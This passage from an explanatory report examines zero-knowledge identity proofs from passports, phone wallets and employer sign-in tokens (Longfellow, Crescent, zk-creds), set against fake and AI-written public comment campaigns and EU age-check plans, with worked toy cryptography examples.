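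The prototype's developers list large gaps in it. Holders declare their own age and nationality, and nothing yet verifies either. A holder who loses the secret loses the identity permanently, and nobody can revoke an entry. Ten identities need deposits of 1 ether, ten times the price of one, whereas Buterin's N² rule would require 10 ether. IPTF nonetheless presents its costs as matching his. Each identity also needs a separate source document, which makes extra identities harder to get as long as the sources are honest. If an attacker can forge the documents, the only remaining barrier is a flat price per identity, which Buterin set out to avoid. The developers say that World ID gives the strongest available guarantee of one identity per person but requires special hardware and central enrolment.

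Plurality also makes it harder for a service to enforce bans, because each further kind of identity it accepts gives a banned user another way back in. Buterin's fears apply mainly when one form of identity gets close to 100% market share, because services can then demand it as the only way to log in. World ID is nowhere near that among the general public, but it could get there quickly inside a single company if the employer puts an Orb in the office and requires a badge for every meeting.

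## Passports and phone wallets: proving citizenship

A government agency that asks for comments on a new rule, or a legislator who reads letters from voters, may want to know that each sender is a real person from the right country. A personhood credential shows that the sender is a real person, but not which country they are from. A passport chip already stores the holder's nationality, signed by the issuing state, and many phones now hold a digital licence or identity card with a similar signature.

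### Comments from people who never sent them

Paid contractors produced part of the 2017 flood of comments on net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally). New York's Attorney General found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake and that a broadband industry campaign had paid for millions of them, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The contractors attached real people's names and email addresses, taken from old files and hacked data, to 8.5 million comments and half a million letters to Congress, according to Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments*. Penalties and repayments came to $4.4 million, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. On the other side, one college student used a script to send about seven million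 comments supporting the rules.

The comments looked suspicious because so many were repeated. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that only 6% were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. Language models remove this warning sign by wording each comment differently. In a test that Schneier on Security describes, researchers sent 1,000 different machine-written comments to a US consultation on the Medicaid health programme. Officials accepted them as genuine, and the researchers then had to identify them and ask for their removal.

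In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution regulator voted 7–5 against a plan to put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails opposing the plan had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered lobbying platform. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the emails. Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 were fake, and it is not clear how the campaign used AI. State lawmakers called for an investigation in March 2026, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) from the Sierra Club, which had supported the plan.

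Cruder methods are still in use. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments in favour of a US proposal on retirement savings and found some in the names of dead people. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) relays that the comments followed five templates, which can be produced without AI. Reporters tried to reach dozens of the supposed senders, and in five cases the person or their family denied sending anything. The comments lacked email addresses, home towns and signatures, as The New Republic notes, so the agency had little to check.

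A proof made from a passport would have stopped most of these fakes, because neither a contractor with a stolen mailing list nor a student with a script has the passports needed to make one. It would not stop a lobby group from writing a letter and persuading real people to send it, which is legal. Two of the five people who answered the Californian regulator confirmed that they had sent their letters.

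### Letters to 7,200 legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, tested whether machine-written letters pass as letters from voters. In 2020 they asked undergraduates to write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, on these letters and had it write more. They used a program to send 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators. They then compared the reply rates, assuming that a busy office would ignore a letter that looked robotic.

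According to the Brookings article, legislators answered the model's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. Response rates were almost the same on guns and health care. The model's rate was slightly higher on education, though the difference was not statistically significant, and about 4 points lower on the other three issues. At least one legislator grew suspicious of a letter in which "Rebecca Johnson" was a single father.

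A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, since an office may send a form reply to everyone. GPT-3 is also long out of date, and a current model would rarely make the Rebecca Johnson mistake. But the students' letters were also fake, because a handful of undergraduates cannot be constituents of thousands of legislators across the country. Their letters got the most replies overall, and even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not have flagged them.

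### What a state signs on a passport chip

Most passports issued today contain a chip that a phone can read. One file on the chip holds the two lines of characters printed at the bottom of the photo page, which include the holder's name, nationality, date of birth and passport number. Another holds the photograph. The issuing state hashes each file and signs the list of hashes.

This resembles the salted-hash method for driving licences, but it is less private. The name and the nationality are in the same file, under one hash, so a verifier who wants to check the nationality directly has to see the name as well. A zero-knowledge proof gets round this without any change to the passport. Apps such as ZKPassport and Self work roughly as follows:

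1. Alice photographs the photo page. The passport number, birth date and expiry date together unlock the chip, so that a stranger cannot read it through her bag.
2. She holds the passport against her phone, which copies the files and the signed list.
3. The app computes a proof of several statements at once. The file's hash is in the list. The signature on the list is valid under a key that belongs to a state. The passport has not expired. And characters 55 to 57 of the 88 in the file are "USA".
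4. The agency checks the proof against a published list of states' keys. It learns that the sender has a US passport, and nothing else in the file.

Those three characters record nationality, which is not always the same as citizenship. People born in American Samoa are generally US nationals but not US citizens. Their passports have the same "USA" code as citizens' passports, and the proof does not cover the endorsement that notes the difference.

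### Counting each passport once

An agency also needs to know that 10,000 comments came from 10,000 different people. The service-specific pseudonyms described earlier depend on a secret that the issuer signed without seeing it. No passport office has signed such a secret for Alice, so an app has to get her pseudonym from somewhere else.

One method, used for ZKPassport's basic identifier, is to hash the passport's signed data together with the service's name to produce a code. This needs no enrolment, and the same passport always produces the same code at the same service. However, a state that keeps the data it signed can compute every citizen's code and find out who sent a critical comment. A hotel that copied the chip at check-in could do the same for its guests.

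Self uses enrolment instead. Alice's phone picks a secret and adds a sealed version of it to a public list, along with a one-time code computed from her passport. If she tries to enrol the same passport again, the matching code blocks her. Her later pseudonyms come from the secret, which the state does not know, so the state can work out that she enrolled but not what she did afterwards.

### Using the passport once

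zk-creds, one of the systems in Rosenberg's dissertation, is a general design of this second kind. Alice's phone puts her passport details and a secret into a commitment, a sealed value that hides its contents and that she cannot alter later. The phone proves in zero knowledge that the details match a properly signed passport, and the commitment goes on a public list. From then on she proves, much as a World ID user does, that some entry on the list is hers, and also that it contains the nationality "USA".

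Rosenberg compares anonymous credentials to a public library, where a new member shows proof of address once and gets a card with no identifying information on it. Checking the passport's signature is slow, but it happens at enrolment, so later proofs are quick. In a test case where a passport holder opened age-restricted videos anonymously, a proof took less than 150 milliseconds.

zk-creds also needs no issuer with a signing key, which a thief could steal or an insider misuse. The list can be a blockchain or a transparency log, a public record that nobody can quietly edit. Because zk-creds relies on Groth16, a proof system that requires a one-off setup for each kind of statement, a different secret needs guarding. Anyone who kept the random numbers from the setup could forge proofs, and so could invent citizens.

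Alice's anonymity set is also limited to the Americans on the list, not all Americans. If only forty have enrolled and she sends her comment five minutes after joining, someone watching the list can make a good guess that she wrote it. Her entry can also stay on the list after she loses her citizenship, because the passport office may not know the list exists and so won't ask anyone to remove her.

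### Copied chips, second passports and renewals

The proofs so far use only the data from the chip, so anyone who has a copy of that data can make the same proof as the owner. Border officers, hotels and car hire firms can read it with the passport open in front of them. If a thief enrols with a copy first, the real owner may be unable to enrol because the passport is already on the list.

Many passport chips hold a private key that a reader cannot extract, and the matching public key is among the files the state signed. To show that the user has the passport and not just a copy of its files, an app can send the chip a random challenge and include the chip's answer in the proof. Some countries' passports lack this key, and the holder has to take the passport out for each new challenge. An app can also compare a selfie with the photograph on the chip, but it does this on the user's own phone,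 so the verifier has to trust that nobody has tampered with the app.

Dual nationals have two passports with no number in common, so they get two pseudonyms. This doesn't matter to an agency that wants only Americans, because only one of the passports is American. But a website trying to limit each person to one account will give them two. Some countries, including the United States and Britain, also issue a second passport to certain frequent travellers, who can be counted twice as citizens of the same country.

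Renewal causes a similar problem for everyone. A new passport has a new number and a new signature, so it produces a new code. This lets a banned user escape the ban, as a new secret would have let Bob do, and may cause an honest user to lose their account. The state normally cancels the old booklet, but its signature stays mathematically valid until the expiry date, so one person may have two usable passports for a while. A dead person's passport can keep working for the same reason. Some countries put a lifelong personal number in the signed data, which would give a more stable code. Most do not, and a code based on name and birth date would change if someone took a new name when they married, and would sometimes be the same for two people.

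### Longfellow: proving possession of an ID on a phone

With a phone wallet, Alice doesn't need to scan anything, because the issuer has already put a signed ID on her phone. Most such IDs use the ECDSA signature scheme and the SHA-256 hash function, which were not designed for zero-knowledge proofs. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt, explains in *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials* that signatures suited to these proofs lack government approval, and that even with approval, replacing all existing licences and passports would take years.

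Longfellow, which Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google published in 2024, works with the IDs people already have. For example, a website might want to know whether Alice is over 18.

1. The website sends her phone a random challenge.
2. A secure chip in the phone signs the challenge with a private key that never leaves the chip. The issuer included the matching public key in the ID when it signed it.
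3. The wallet computes a proof that the issuer's signature on the ID is valid, that the ID contains a certain public key, that this key's owner signed the challenge, and that the hash of "over 18: yes" is in the signed list.
4. The website checks the proof against the issuer's public key. It never sees the signatures, the phone's public key or the list of hashes, any of which would let it recognise Alice later.

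The second step, device binding, helps explain why Google did not adopt BBS signatures, which are far easier to prove things about. Frigo, shelat and colleagues (2026) say in *libZK* that device binding and support for existing systems rule out BBS signatures.

To use this design for public comments, an agency would have to include a hash of the comment in the challenge to tie the proof to the text. The design would also need a pseudonym, which the four steps above do not produce, to stop one licence holder from posing as many people.

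### How the wallet avoids a huge calculation

Longfellow first turns all the checks in step 3 into one very large calculation, made only of additions and multiplications, that gives zero if every check passes. The website cannot repeat the calculation because it does not have Alice's data, so it uses a technique called sumcheck to test the result at a few random points.

For example, the formula could be g(a, b) = 3ab + 2a + b, computed modulo 23. If a and b can each be 0 or 1, its values are 0, 1, 2 and 6. The phone sends 9 as the claimed sum of these values.

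1. The phone adds up over b alone and sends what is left, 7a + 1. The website tries a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
2. The website picks a random value for a, say 5. The expression becomes 36, which leaves 13, so the phone now has to show that g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) add up to 13.
3. The phone sends g(5, b), which is 16b + 10. The website tries b = 0 and b = 1 and gets 10 + 26 = 36, which again leaves 13.
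4. The website picks b = 4, and 16·4 + 10 = 74 leaves 5. It then works out g(5, 4) from the original formula, which is 60 + 10 + 4 = 74, and also gets 5.

The website evaluated the original formula once instead of four times. With 20 variables, the sum would have over a million values, but the website would still evaluate the formula only once, after 20 rounds. If the phone had sent a false total of 10, it would also have had to send a false expression in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the false expression would match the true one at the randomly chosen a with a probability of at most 1 in 23, and far less with numbers of realistic size.

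The phone's messages in this exchange would leak information about the ID, so Longfellow commits to random numbers and then adds one to each message to hide it. A second proof system, Ligero, shows that the original messages would have passed all the website's checks. Ligero's commitments use only hashes. The wallet also derives the website's random choices by hashing, as in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, so it can send everything at once.

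In Frigo and shelat's 2024 paper, making a proof from a complete mobile ID took 1.17 seconds on a Pixel 6 Pro phone, and checking it took 0.68 seconds. A proof is roughly 300 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. (Microsoft's Crescent needed 140 seconds of one-off preparation for a driving licence on a workstation.) Most of the work comes from the ID's format rather than its signatures. Frigo and colleagues can prove possession of a single ECDSA signature in 16.7 milliseconds on a recent Mac.

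### Where Longfellow runs

According to Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat in *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*, Google Wallet uses Longfellow, and people can use it to prove things about themselves to the dating app Bumble. Google published the code in July 2025. Stapelberg (2025), in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, presents the release as support for age checks in the European Union, in partnership with the German bank group Sparkasse. ISRG has since written a second, compatible version, which its partners plan to build into wwWallet, a European identity wallet. Three security reviews found no fault in the proof scheme, but one found serious problems in the code, which Google has fixed.

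The European Union has been slower. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet's technical blueprint, as quoted by Frigo and colleagues, states that salted hashes always let the issuer link a person's presentations, and calls zero-knowledge proofs "the only viable mitigation". Yet the specification for the EU's separate age-check app planned Longfellow only as an experimental feature of a later version. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, reported in August 2026 that the zero-knowledge features worked only in a closed demonstration build, not in the public app.

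The EU plans to ban children under 13 from social media and to use the free app for the age checks, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). Burt (2026) reports that the proposed law, the EU KIDS Act, would extend checks to app stores, games and AI services, with the identity wallets as the long-term method (*EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*).

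### Whether it is quantum-safe

On 2 September 2026 Google donated Longfellow to the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance, a group under Linux Foundation Europe. In *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*, Shelat (2026) hopes that people will adopt Longfellow "as a quantum-safe standard for digital identity applications". But a large quantum computer could break ECDSA, the signature scheme used on the IDs that Longfellow works with.

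The proof system itself is quantum-resistant. Its security depends only on SHA-256, and researchers know of no quantum attack that would break a hash function of that strength. This matters most for privacy, which is probably the more important guarantee for a whistleblower. If Contoso saved a copy of Alice's proof today and bought a quantum computer in 2040, it still could not extract her name from the proof.

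Longfellow does not protect against forged IDs. Someone with a quantum computer could work out an issuer's private key from its public key, then sign an ID that names a nonexistent person and contains the forger's own phone key. Longfellow would produce a valid proof from this ID, and the statement in the proof would be true, because the ID would have a valid signature. Zero knowledge would also make the forgery harder to catch, because the proof hides the ID's number. If the forger had to show the number, the issuer could look it up and find no record.

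To close the gap, issuers would have to sign IDs with a quantum-safe scheme, and phones would need secure chips that support one. Longfellow can handle such signatures, but more slowly. Frigo and colleagues report that a proof about one signature in ML-DSA, a new US standard, takes 858 milliseconds on a Mac, about 51 times as long as for ECDSA on the same kind of computer. Phones are slower, and a device-bound ID needs two signatures. ISRG describes Longfellow as a near-term answer and says that longer-term solutions based on post-quantum cryptography are still needed.

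### Citizenship, residence and age

What a sender needs to prove depends on who receives the message. US law lets any interested person, including a foreigner, comment on a proposed federal rule, so an agency may care more that the sender exists than that they are a citizen. A state legislator wants to hear from people in the district. A social network may only have to keep children out. Identity documents differ in which of these facts they contain.

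| Document | Citizenship | Residence | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport chip | Nationality | Usually no | Yes |
| US mobile driving licence | Usually no | Usually an address | Yes |
| EU wallet identity data | Nationality | Optional | Yes |
| EU age-check app | No | No | Yes |

An American driving licence is poor evidence of citizenship because states also license foreigners. A passport would have shown the legislators in Kreps and Kriner's study that a writer was American, but not whether she lived in Ohio.

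A document can also contain facts that its holder can't prove in zero knowledge, because someone must first write the calculation for each kind of statement and have it audited. This is difficult with Longfellow's public tools. ISRG gives country of residence as an example of what such a proof could show, but Longfellow's designers list the Bumble login and the EU's age checks as its uses. For now, deployed wallets are set up to prove only age this way. A sender needs a passport app to prove citizenship anonymously, and will usually have to prove residence by disclosing part of an address with the salted-hash method, which includes a signature that others can recognise.

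### Websites that ask too much, and people without documents

EFF argued in July 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs don't limit what the party requesting proof can ask for, or how often. A website can demand a name and address as well as an age, and can ask again every day. If proof becomes easy to give, websites may ask for it far more often than anyone now asks to see a physical ID.

Under EU law, a website that wants to use the identity wallets must register which data it intends to request, and must not ask for more. The law doesn't settle how strictly regulators will judge what a website needs, and most of the world has no such rule.

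In August 2026 EFF added that an issuer could track each use of a credential, or cut a person off from the internet under government pressure. Over 400 security researchers had signed an open letter against age checks, largely because of such central points of failure. EFF also described how a researcher quickly wrote a browser extension that made the EU app accept the same "over 18" token repeatedly.

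The tracking objection doesn't apply to Longfellow as designed, because the phone computes the proof without contacting the issuer. It is a fairer criticism of the EU app as it stood that August, when the zero-knowledge features were off and an issuer that colluded with websites could recognise its own signatures. The browser extension exploited the same unfinished app, and a fresh challenge signed by the phone's chip is meant to prevent that kind of reuse.

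Iain Corby, executive director of the Age Verification Providers Association, replied that EFF had blamed a sound technology for bad deployments. He argued that a well-designed system doesn't need a single issuer and can prevent the issuer from learning where people use their proofs, and that independent audits can confirm that it does. His reply answers the concern about tracking well, but it doesn't address excessive demands or people without papers. Longfellow's designers, Frigo and colleagues, have been more modest about their work. In a presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force, they relayed security engineer Eric Rescorla's view that a proof scheme is only one piece of a very big architecture.

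Exclusion is the harder problem. EFF points out that documents expire, addresses change and some people cannot get an ID at all. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi warn in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that credentials from central authorities can shut people out and create new points of control. The plans for the EU's age-check app also included device checks run by Google and Apple, which a user urged the developers to drop in *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*. Anyone whose phone fails those checks could be locked out despite having a valid identity card.

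Roughly half of Americans have no passport, so an agency that required passport proofs would turn away many real people. It could make the proof optional and count comments with and without it separately, but officials would probably give less weight to those without it. Schneier on Security warned in 2021 that if fakes discredited public comments, this would benefit lobbyists who can prove who they are. An optional proof would give passport holders a similar but smaller advantage.

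## Crescent: proving employment from an employer's sign-in token

Many employers issue a signed record whenever a member of staff logs in. Crescent, a system from Microsoft Research, turns this record into an anonymous proof of employment. Companies already use similar records to prove employment without anonymity, most visibly on LinkedIn. A passport or driving licence can't prove employment because neither records where its holder works.

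### Workplace badges on LinkedIn

LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns, lets members add a badge to their profile confirming where they work. One way to get the badge is through Microsoft Entra Verified ID, a service that companies can use to issue digital employee IDs. Microsoft announced the scheme in April 2023, and Daily.Entra.News' *Create a custom authentication extension for account recovery claim validation* tracks the service's current documentation. It works as follows:

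1. Contoso sets up an employee ID, which the service fills in from the company's staff directory.
2. Alice signs in to her work account through Microsoft's Authenticator app. The app passes a token to the issuing service, which checks it and sends back a credential with Contoso's signature.
3. She shares the credential with LinkedIn, which checks the signature and adds the badge to her profile.

In September 2026 LinkedIn said that more than 115 million members had verified their identity or workplace, and that another 75 were doing so every minute. The total combines the two kinds of check, so it doesn't show how many people have proved where they work or how many used Entra to do so.

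The Entra route may account for few of them. Microsoft tested it with more than 70 organisations, but LainRobertson (2024) noted on a Microsoft forum, in *LinkedIn workplace verification*, that by February 2024 the sign-up page described the preview as paused. When zhou yang (2025) asked in April 2025, in *LinkedIn verification with Microsoft tenant id*, why an application had gone unanswered, a moderator replied that the preview was still on hold and closed to new organisations, though Microsoft planned to relaunch it. Members can also verify a workplace with a company email address, a route open to staff at more than 4,000 organisations at launch, according to Petri's *LinkedIn Gets Free Profile Verification Features to Prove Identity and Employment*.

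LinkedIn now requires workplace verification from anyone who adds or updates a leadership or recruiter role, according to Help Net Security's *LinkedIn expands company verification, mandates workplace checks for certain roles*. It is also running a pilot in which selected companies can require verification from everyone who claims to work for them.

A badge on a named profile is no use to Alice, and the credential behind it would not hide her either. It contains Contoso's signature, which is the same every time she shows it, and an identifier for its holder. Authenticator once used a separate identifier for each relationship, but in early 2022 Microsoft replaced these with a single one that the holder uses with every issuer and verifier, so separate uses of the credential can be linked.

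### An employee at a clinic

In *Crescent*, Paquin, Policharla and Zaverucha (2024) describe how to make an anonymous proof from an employer's sign-in token without changing the employer's systems. They published a draft in December 2024, and Microsoft announced the software library in August 2025.

In Crescent's demonstration, a Contoso employee's benefits include mental health care from an online clinic, Fabrikam. If she logged in to the clinic with her work account, the clinic would receive her name, and Contoso's sign-in service could record the visit. With Crescent, she gets a proof-of-employment token from Contoso and stores it in a wallet in her browser. The wallet then makes a proof for the clinic, which learns that she works at Contoso but not who she is. Contoso doesn't learn that she contacted the clinic.

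Contoso still knows that Alice fetched a token, and Paquin notes that timing and internet addresses can reveal who someone is. If Alice fetched a token at 14:02 and the journalist received her letter at 14:05, Contoso could search that afternoon's logs and narrow the possible senders to a short list. She could protect herself by waiting a few weeks to send the letter if her token is long-lasting, as the demonstration assumes, but an ordinary sign-in token often expires after about an hour.

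The demonstration uses its own protocol for issuing tokens and presenting proofs. Microsoft believes Crescent could also fit into OpenID Connect, the standard behind most "sign in with" buttons, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft introduces ZKPs with unlinkability to preserve digital ID privacy*.

### What the proof checks

The sample token in the paper belongs to alice@contoso.com. Besides her name and email address, it contains an account number and several other identifiers, any of which would reveal her identity if she handed over the token.

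A JSON Web Token has three parts: a header, a payload with the facts about the user, and a signature. Crescent's proof shows that Alice has a token that passes these checks:

1. Split the token into its three parts and decode them.
2. Hash the header and payload together.
3. Check the signature on that hash against the issuer's public key.
4. Find the relevant fields in the payload and pass them on to the next stage. The email address becomes two fields, "alice" and "contoso.com".

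The sample token has an RSA signature, the older of the two kinds in common use. As a small example, suppose the issuer's public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the token's hash is 4. The issuer knows that 33 is 3 × 11, so it can work out a private number, 7. It raises 4 to the power of 7 and divides the result by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. To check the signature, a verifier computes 16^3 = 4,096 and confirms that dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. Real keys replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, which outsiders cannot feasibly factor.

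Crescent must express all four checks as a list of equations, called constraints, each with one multiplication. The equation b·b = b, for instance, forces b to be 0 or 1. The sample token needs about 1.58 million constraints. Roughly a million of them are for hashing, because the hash function, SHA-256, operates on individual bits and the constraints must cover each one. The RSA check needs only about 250,000. A mobile driving licence needs 2.64 million, mostly because its ECDSA signature is awkward to check in this form.

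### One slow proof, used many times

Proving millions of constraints takes a computer many seconds, but nearly all of that work is the same each time Alice uses her token. Crescent does this shared work once, in a step called Prepare, and stores the proof. When Alice needs a presentation, a quick step called Show adapts the stored proof. The recipient checks the adapted proof in a third step, called Verify.

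Sending the same stored proof each time would make Alice's presentations linkable, so she needs to change the proof while keeping it valid. Groth16, the proof system that both Crescent and zk-creds use, allows this.

A Groth16 proof consists of three numbers, A, B and C. The verifier checks them along with a fourth number, L, which combines all the fields from the token. A small version of the check, again modulo 23, might be that A·B equals 6 + L + 2·C. Suppose Alice's fields combine to L = 5 and her stored proof is A = 4, B = 10, C = 3. The left side is 40 and the right side is 17. Dividing 40 by 23 leaves a remainder of 17, so the two sides match and the proof passes.

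To disguise the proof, she picks three random numbers, say 3, 2 and 1:

- She divides A by 3, which gives 9, because 3·9 = 27 leaves 4.
- She multiplies B by 3 and adds 3·2·2, which gives 42, or 19.
- She adds 2·4 to C and subtracts 1, which gives 10.
- She adds 1·2 to L, which gives 7.

The new numbers pass the same check. The left side is 9·19 = 171, which leaves 10, and the right side is 6 + 7 + 20 = 33, which also leaves 10. Next week she can pick three other random numbers and make a new proof, which nobody can match to this one.

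Because the numbers in this example are exposed, anyone could make up an A, B and C that fit. The real system hides them in roughly the way that Alice's public key, 2^7, hides her 7. It does this with elliptic curves, which much of modern cryptography relies on. A technique called a pairing lets the verifier check a product of hidden numbers without uncovering them.

### Showing the domain and hiding the username

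The disguised L also hides the token's fields, so Alice still has to show that one of them is "contoso.com". She uses an extended version of Schnorr's exchange to prove that she knows a set of fields and a random number that together produce L, and she reveals the domain while keeping the username secret.

Alice can also put a single field into its own commitment and prove further things about that field. Crescent does this with the expiry date. The slow proof can't cover expiry, because whether a token has expired depends on the day she uses it. Revealing the date would be simple but risky. Microsoft's *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems* points out that an exact expiry date might be unique to one person.

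Instead, Alice proves that the expiry date minus today's date is a small positive number. Suppose the token expires on day 15 and today is day 10. The difference is 5, or 101 in binary, and she proves that it fits into three binary digits without revealing it. On day 17 the difference would be −2, which is 21 modulo 23. That needs five binary digits, so the proof would fail. Crescent's version allows 32 digits and works with far larger numbers. The proof shows only that the token has not expired, and Alice may have left Contoso since she got it.

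### How long it takes

Paquin and colleagues timed the system in December 2024 on a six-core workstation with a processor from 2017.

| | Employment token | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|
| Statement proved | Email domain | Over 18 |
| Constraints | 1.58 million | 2.64 million |
| Prepare | 19.2 seconds | 149.7 seconds |
| Show | 28.5 milliseconds | 42.7 milliseconds |
| Verify | 11.7 milliseconds | 18.5 milliseconds |
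| Size of proof | 987 bytes | 1,727 bytes |
| Setup data for Prepare | 594 MB | 1.1 GB |

The proof of employment is about half the size of the token. The expiry check takes more than a third of Show's running time. The licence proof is larger because it needs two such checks, one for the expiry date and one for the age. The setup data is a large download for a phone, but only Prepare needs it, and the later steps use just 56 kilobytes.

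Most of the licence's 149.7 seconds went on code that the authors call highly inefficient, and they expected to bring the total down to about 35 seconds. A later version of the paper still reports about 140 seconds. (Longfellow needs neither the preparation nor the setup data, but sends a much larger proof each time.)

The later version improves device binding, which the 2024 benchmarks leave out. It uses a second proof system, Spartan, to prove, without revealing the chip's public key, that the phone's secure chip signed the verifier's challenge. This increases the time for a presentation from a few hundredths of a second to about one second. The later version also supports tokens that use the salted-hash method. Crescent was still a research project in November 2025. Its code had gone five months without an update, and nobody had published an outside audit or documented a real use.

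### Matching the token to a driving licence

The domain alone doesn't show that a person is behind the account, which could be a shared mailbox. Alice can strengthen her case by proving that the names on her token and a driving licence match, without revealing the name. Paquin and colleagues describe this as an easy extension.

She runs Show on both documents and puts the name from each into a commitment. Suppose her name is encoded as the number 5. For the token, she picks the random number 4 and computes 2^5·3^4, which is 16 modulo 23. For the licence, she picks 2 and computes 2^5·3^2, which is 12 modulo 23. The journalist sees only 16 and 12 and can't recover the name from either, because the random numbers hide it.

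If the journalist divides 16 by 12 modulo 23, the result is 9. The two names cancel out, leaving 3^4 divided by 3^2, or 3^2. Alice uses Schnorr's exchange to prove that she knows which power of 3 gives 9. If the names had differed, some power of 2 would have been left over. With realistic numbers, she could not then have given the proof, because nobody can work out which power of one base number gives the other. With numbers this small she could, because 2 is a power of 3 modulo 23. Crescent's own equation is a little longer because its two commitments are built from different base numbers.

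She then ties the result to her letter by including in the hashed challenge both the letter, as in the Schnorr example, and a random number the journalist sent her. Once both documents are prepared, the whole package takes about a tenth of a second to make and is about 3 kilobytes long.

The journalist now knows that somebody with access to a Contoso token and a matching licence approved this exact letter. The approval could not have come from a shared mailbox such as "Contoso Payroll", which has no driving licence. But the match doesn't prove that both documents belong to one person. A John Smith at Contoso could borrow another John Smith's licence, and someone Contoso hired under a stolen identity may have both documents in the stolen name.

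An honest employee may also fail the test. The comparison is exact, so "Liz Example" on the token won't match "Elizabeth Example" on the licence. A designer could make the proof ignore capital letters and middle names, but each change would let more tokens match someone else's licence.

Using the licence also reduces Alice's privacy somewhat. To check the proof, the journalist needs the public key of the state that issued the licence, and so learns which state that is. When Paquin and colleagues wrote their draft, only eleven US states issued mobile licences. If Alice is one of 12 people among Contoso's 40,000 employees with a Montana mobile licence, using it reduces her anonymity set from 40,000 to 12.

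### Telling one employee from ten

Nothing described so far gives Alice a stable pseudonym, so the clinic can't tell whether one Contoso employee has claimed the benefit for ten friends. Rosenberg argued in the zk-creds project that existing credentials lack the hidden secret a pseudonym needs, and that a system therefore has to issue its own.

Paquin and colleagues disagree and suggest making the secret by hashing together two credentials from different issuers, such as Alice's token and her licence. Contoso has a copy of only the token and the state has a copy of only the licence, so they would have to work together to compute her pseudonym. But she would get a new pseudonym whenever she replaced either document, which makes the method less useful for lasting bans.

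### When somebody else has the token

Alice's proof shows that whoever made it had her token. Anyone else who has the token can make the same proof, as Paquin and colleagues warn in a footnote. Suppose Contoso's staff use their work tokens to log in to a caterer's website and order lunch. The website receives the token itself, not a zero-knowledge proof about it, so a dishonest employee of the caterer could run Prepare and Show on Alice's token and sign a letter to the journalist as an anonymous member of Contoso's staff.

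Recipients of Crescent proofs can't do this, because they never see the token. The danger comes from using the same token for ordinary logins and anonymous signatures. The authors offer two remedies.

One option is to use several credentials, presumably so a website that has seen one still lacks the others. Matching the token to a licence has a similar effect, because the caterer has no licence in Alice's name.

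The other adds a secret that only Alice knows. Many sign-in systems let the user's software supply a value, called a nonce, for the issuer to include in the signed token. Alice's wallet picks a secret and supplies its hash as the nonce. When she signs a letter, the proof must also show that she knows the secret that produced the hash. The caterer can see the hash in her token but can't recover the secret from it.

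Neither remedy stops the issuer from signing a token for an employee it has invented. If Contoso uses Microsoft's sign-in service, Microsoft has the signing key and could do the same. The licence check makes an invented employee harder to pass off, but a company that wanted to plant a false story could ask a real employee to send it.

### What the system assumes

In the miniature check, A·B = 6 + L + 2·C, the 6 and the 2 stand for random numbers that the people running Groth16's one-off setup must destroy. A forger who knows them can make invented fields pass the check. If those fields give L = 5, the forger can set A = 1 and B = 1 and solve for C. C = 18 works because 6 + 5 + 36 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

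Blockchain projects have had many people contribute randomness to the setup in turn, so a forger would need all of them to cheat. All issuers with the same token format and signature method can share one setup, and Paquin expects one to cover American mobile driving licences. A dishonest setup would let people forge proofs, but according to Paquin and colleagues it would not let anyone link Alice's presentations to each other.

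The Crescent paper acknowledges that it does not prove the whole system secure. Its security argument relies on published analyses of the parts and the expectation that they remain secure when combined. Security also depends on the list of constraints being correct. If one of the 1.58 million is missing, a false token might pass, and its proof would look no different from the proof for a genuine token.

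### Future forgeries and past proofs

Crescent's soundness and its privacy rest on different foundations, so a mathematical breakthrough could destroy one and leave the other intact.

Crescent's soundness depends on problems that are too hard for today's computers. A forger with a large quantum computer could work out the issuer's private key and sign a false token, as with the IDs that Longfellow uses. With Crescent, the forger could also attack the proof system by recovering the secret numbers from its setup, then make an accepted proof without a token.

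Privacy doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute. In the miniature example, the journalist received L = 7, which Alice made by adding 1·2 to her real value, 5. She could also have got 7 from 3 by adding 2·2, or from any other starting value with the right random number. All the starting values fit equally well, so no computer, however powerful, can tell which one she used. Cryptographers call this perfect zero knowledge.

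Paquin and colleagues therefore regard forgery as a less urgent problem than the decryption of stored messages. A forger in 2040 can't deceive a website that checked a login in 2026. Alice's letter is a harder case, because the journalist may need to show the proof to a court or an editor years later. By then, a sceptic could argue that someone had forged it recently. The journalist would need an independent record of when the proof arrived, such as a timestamp from a service that the sceptic trusts.

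### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

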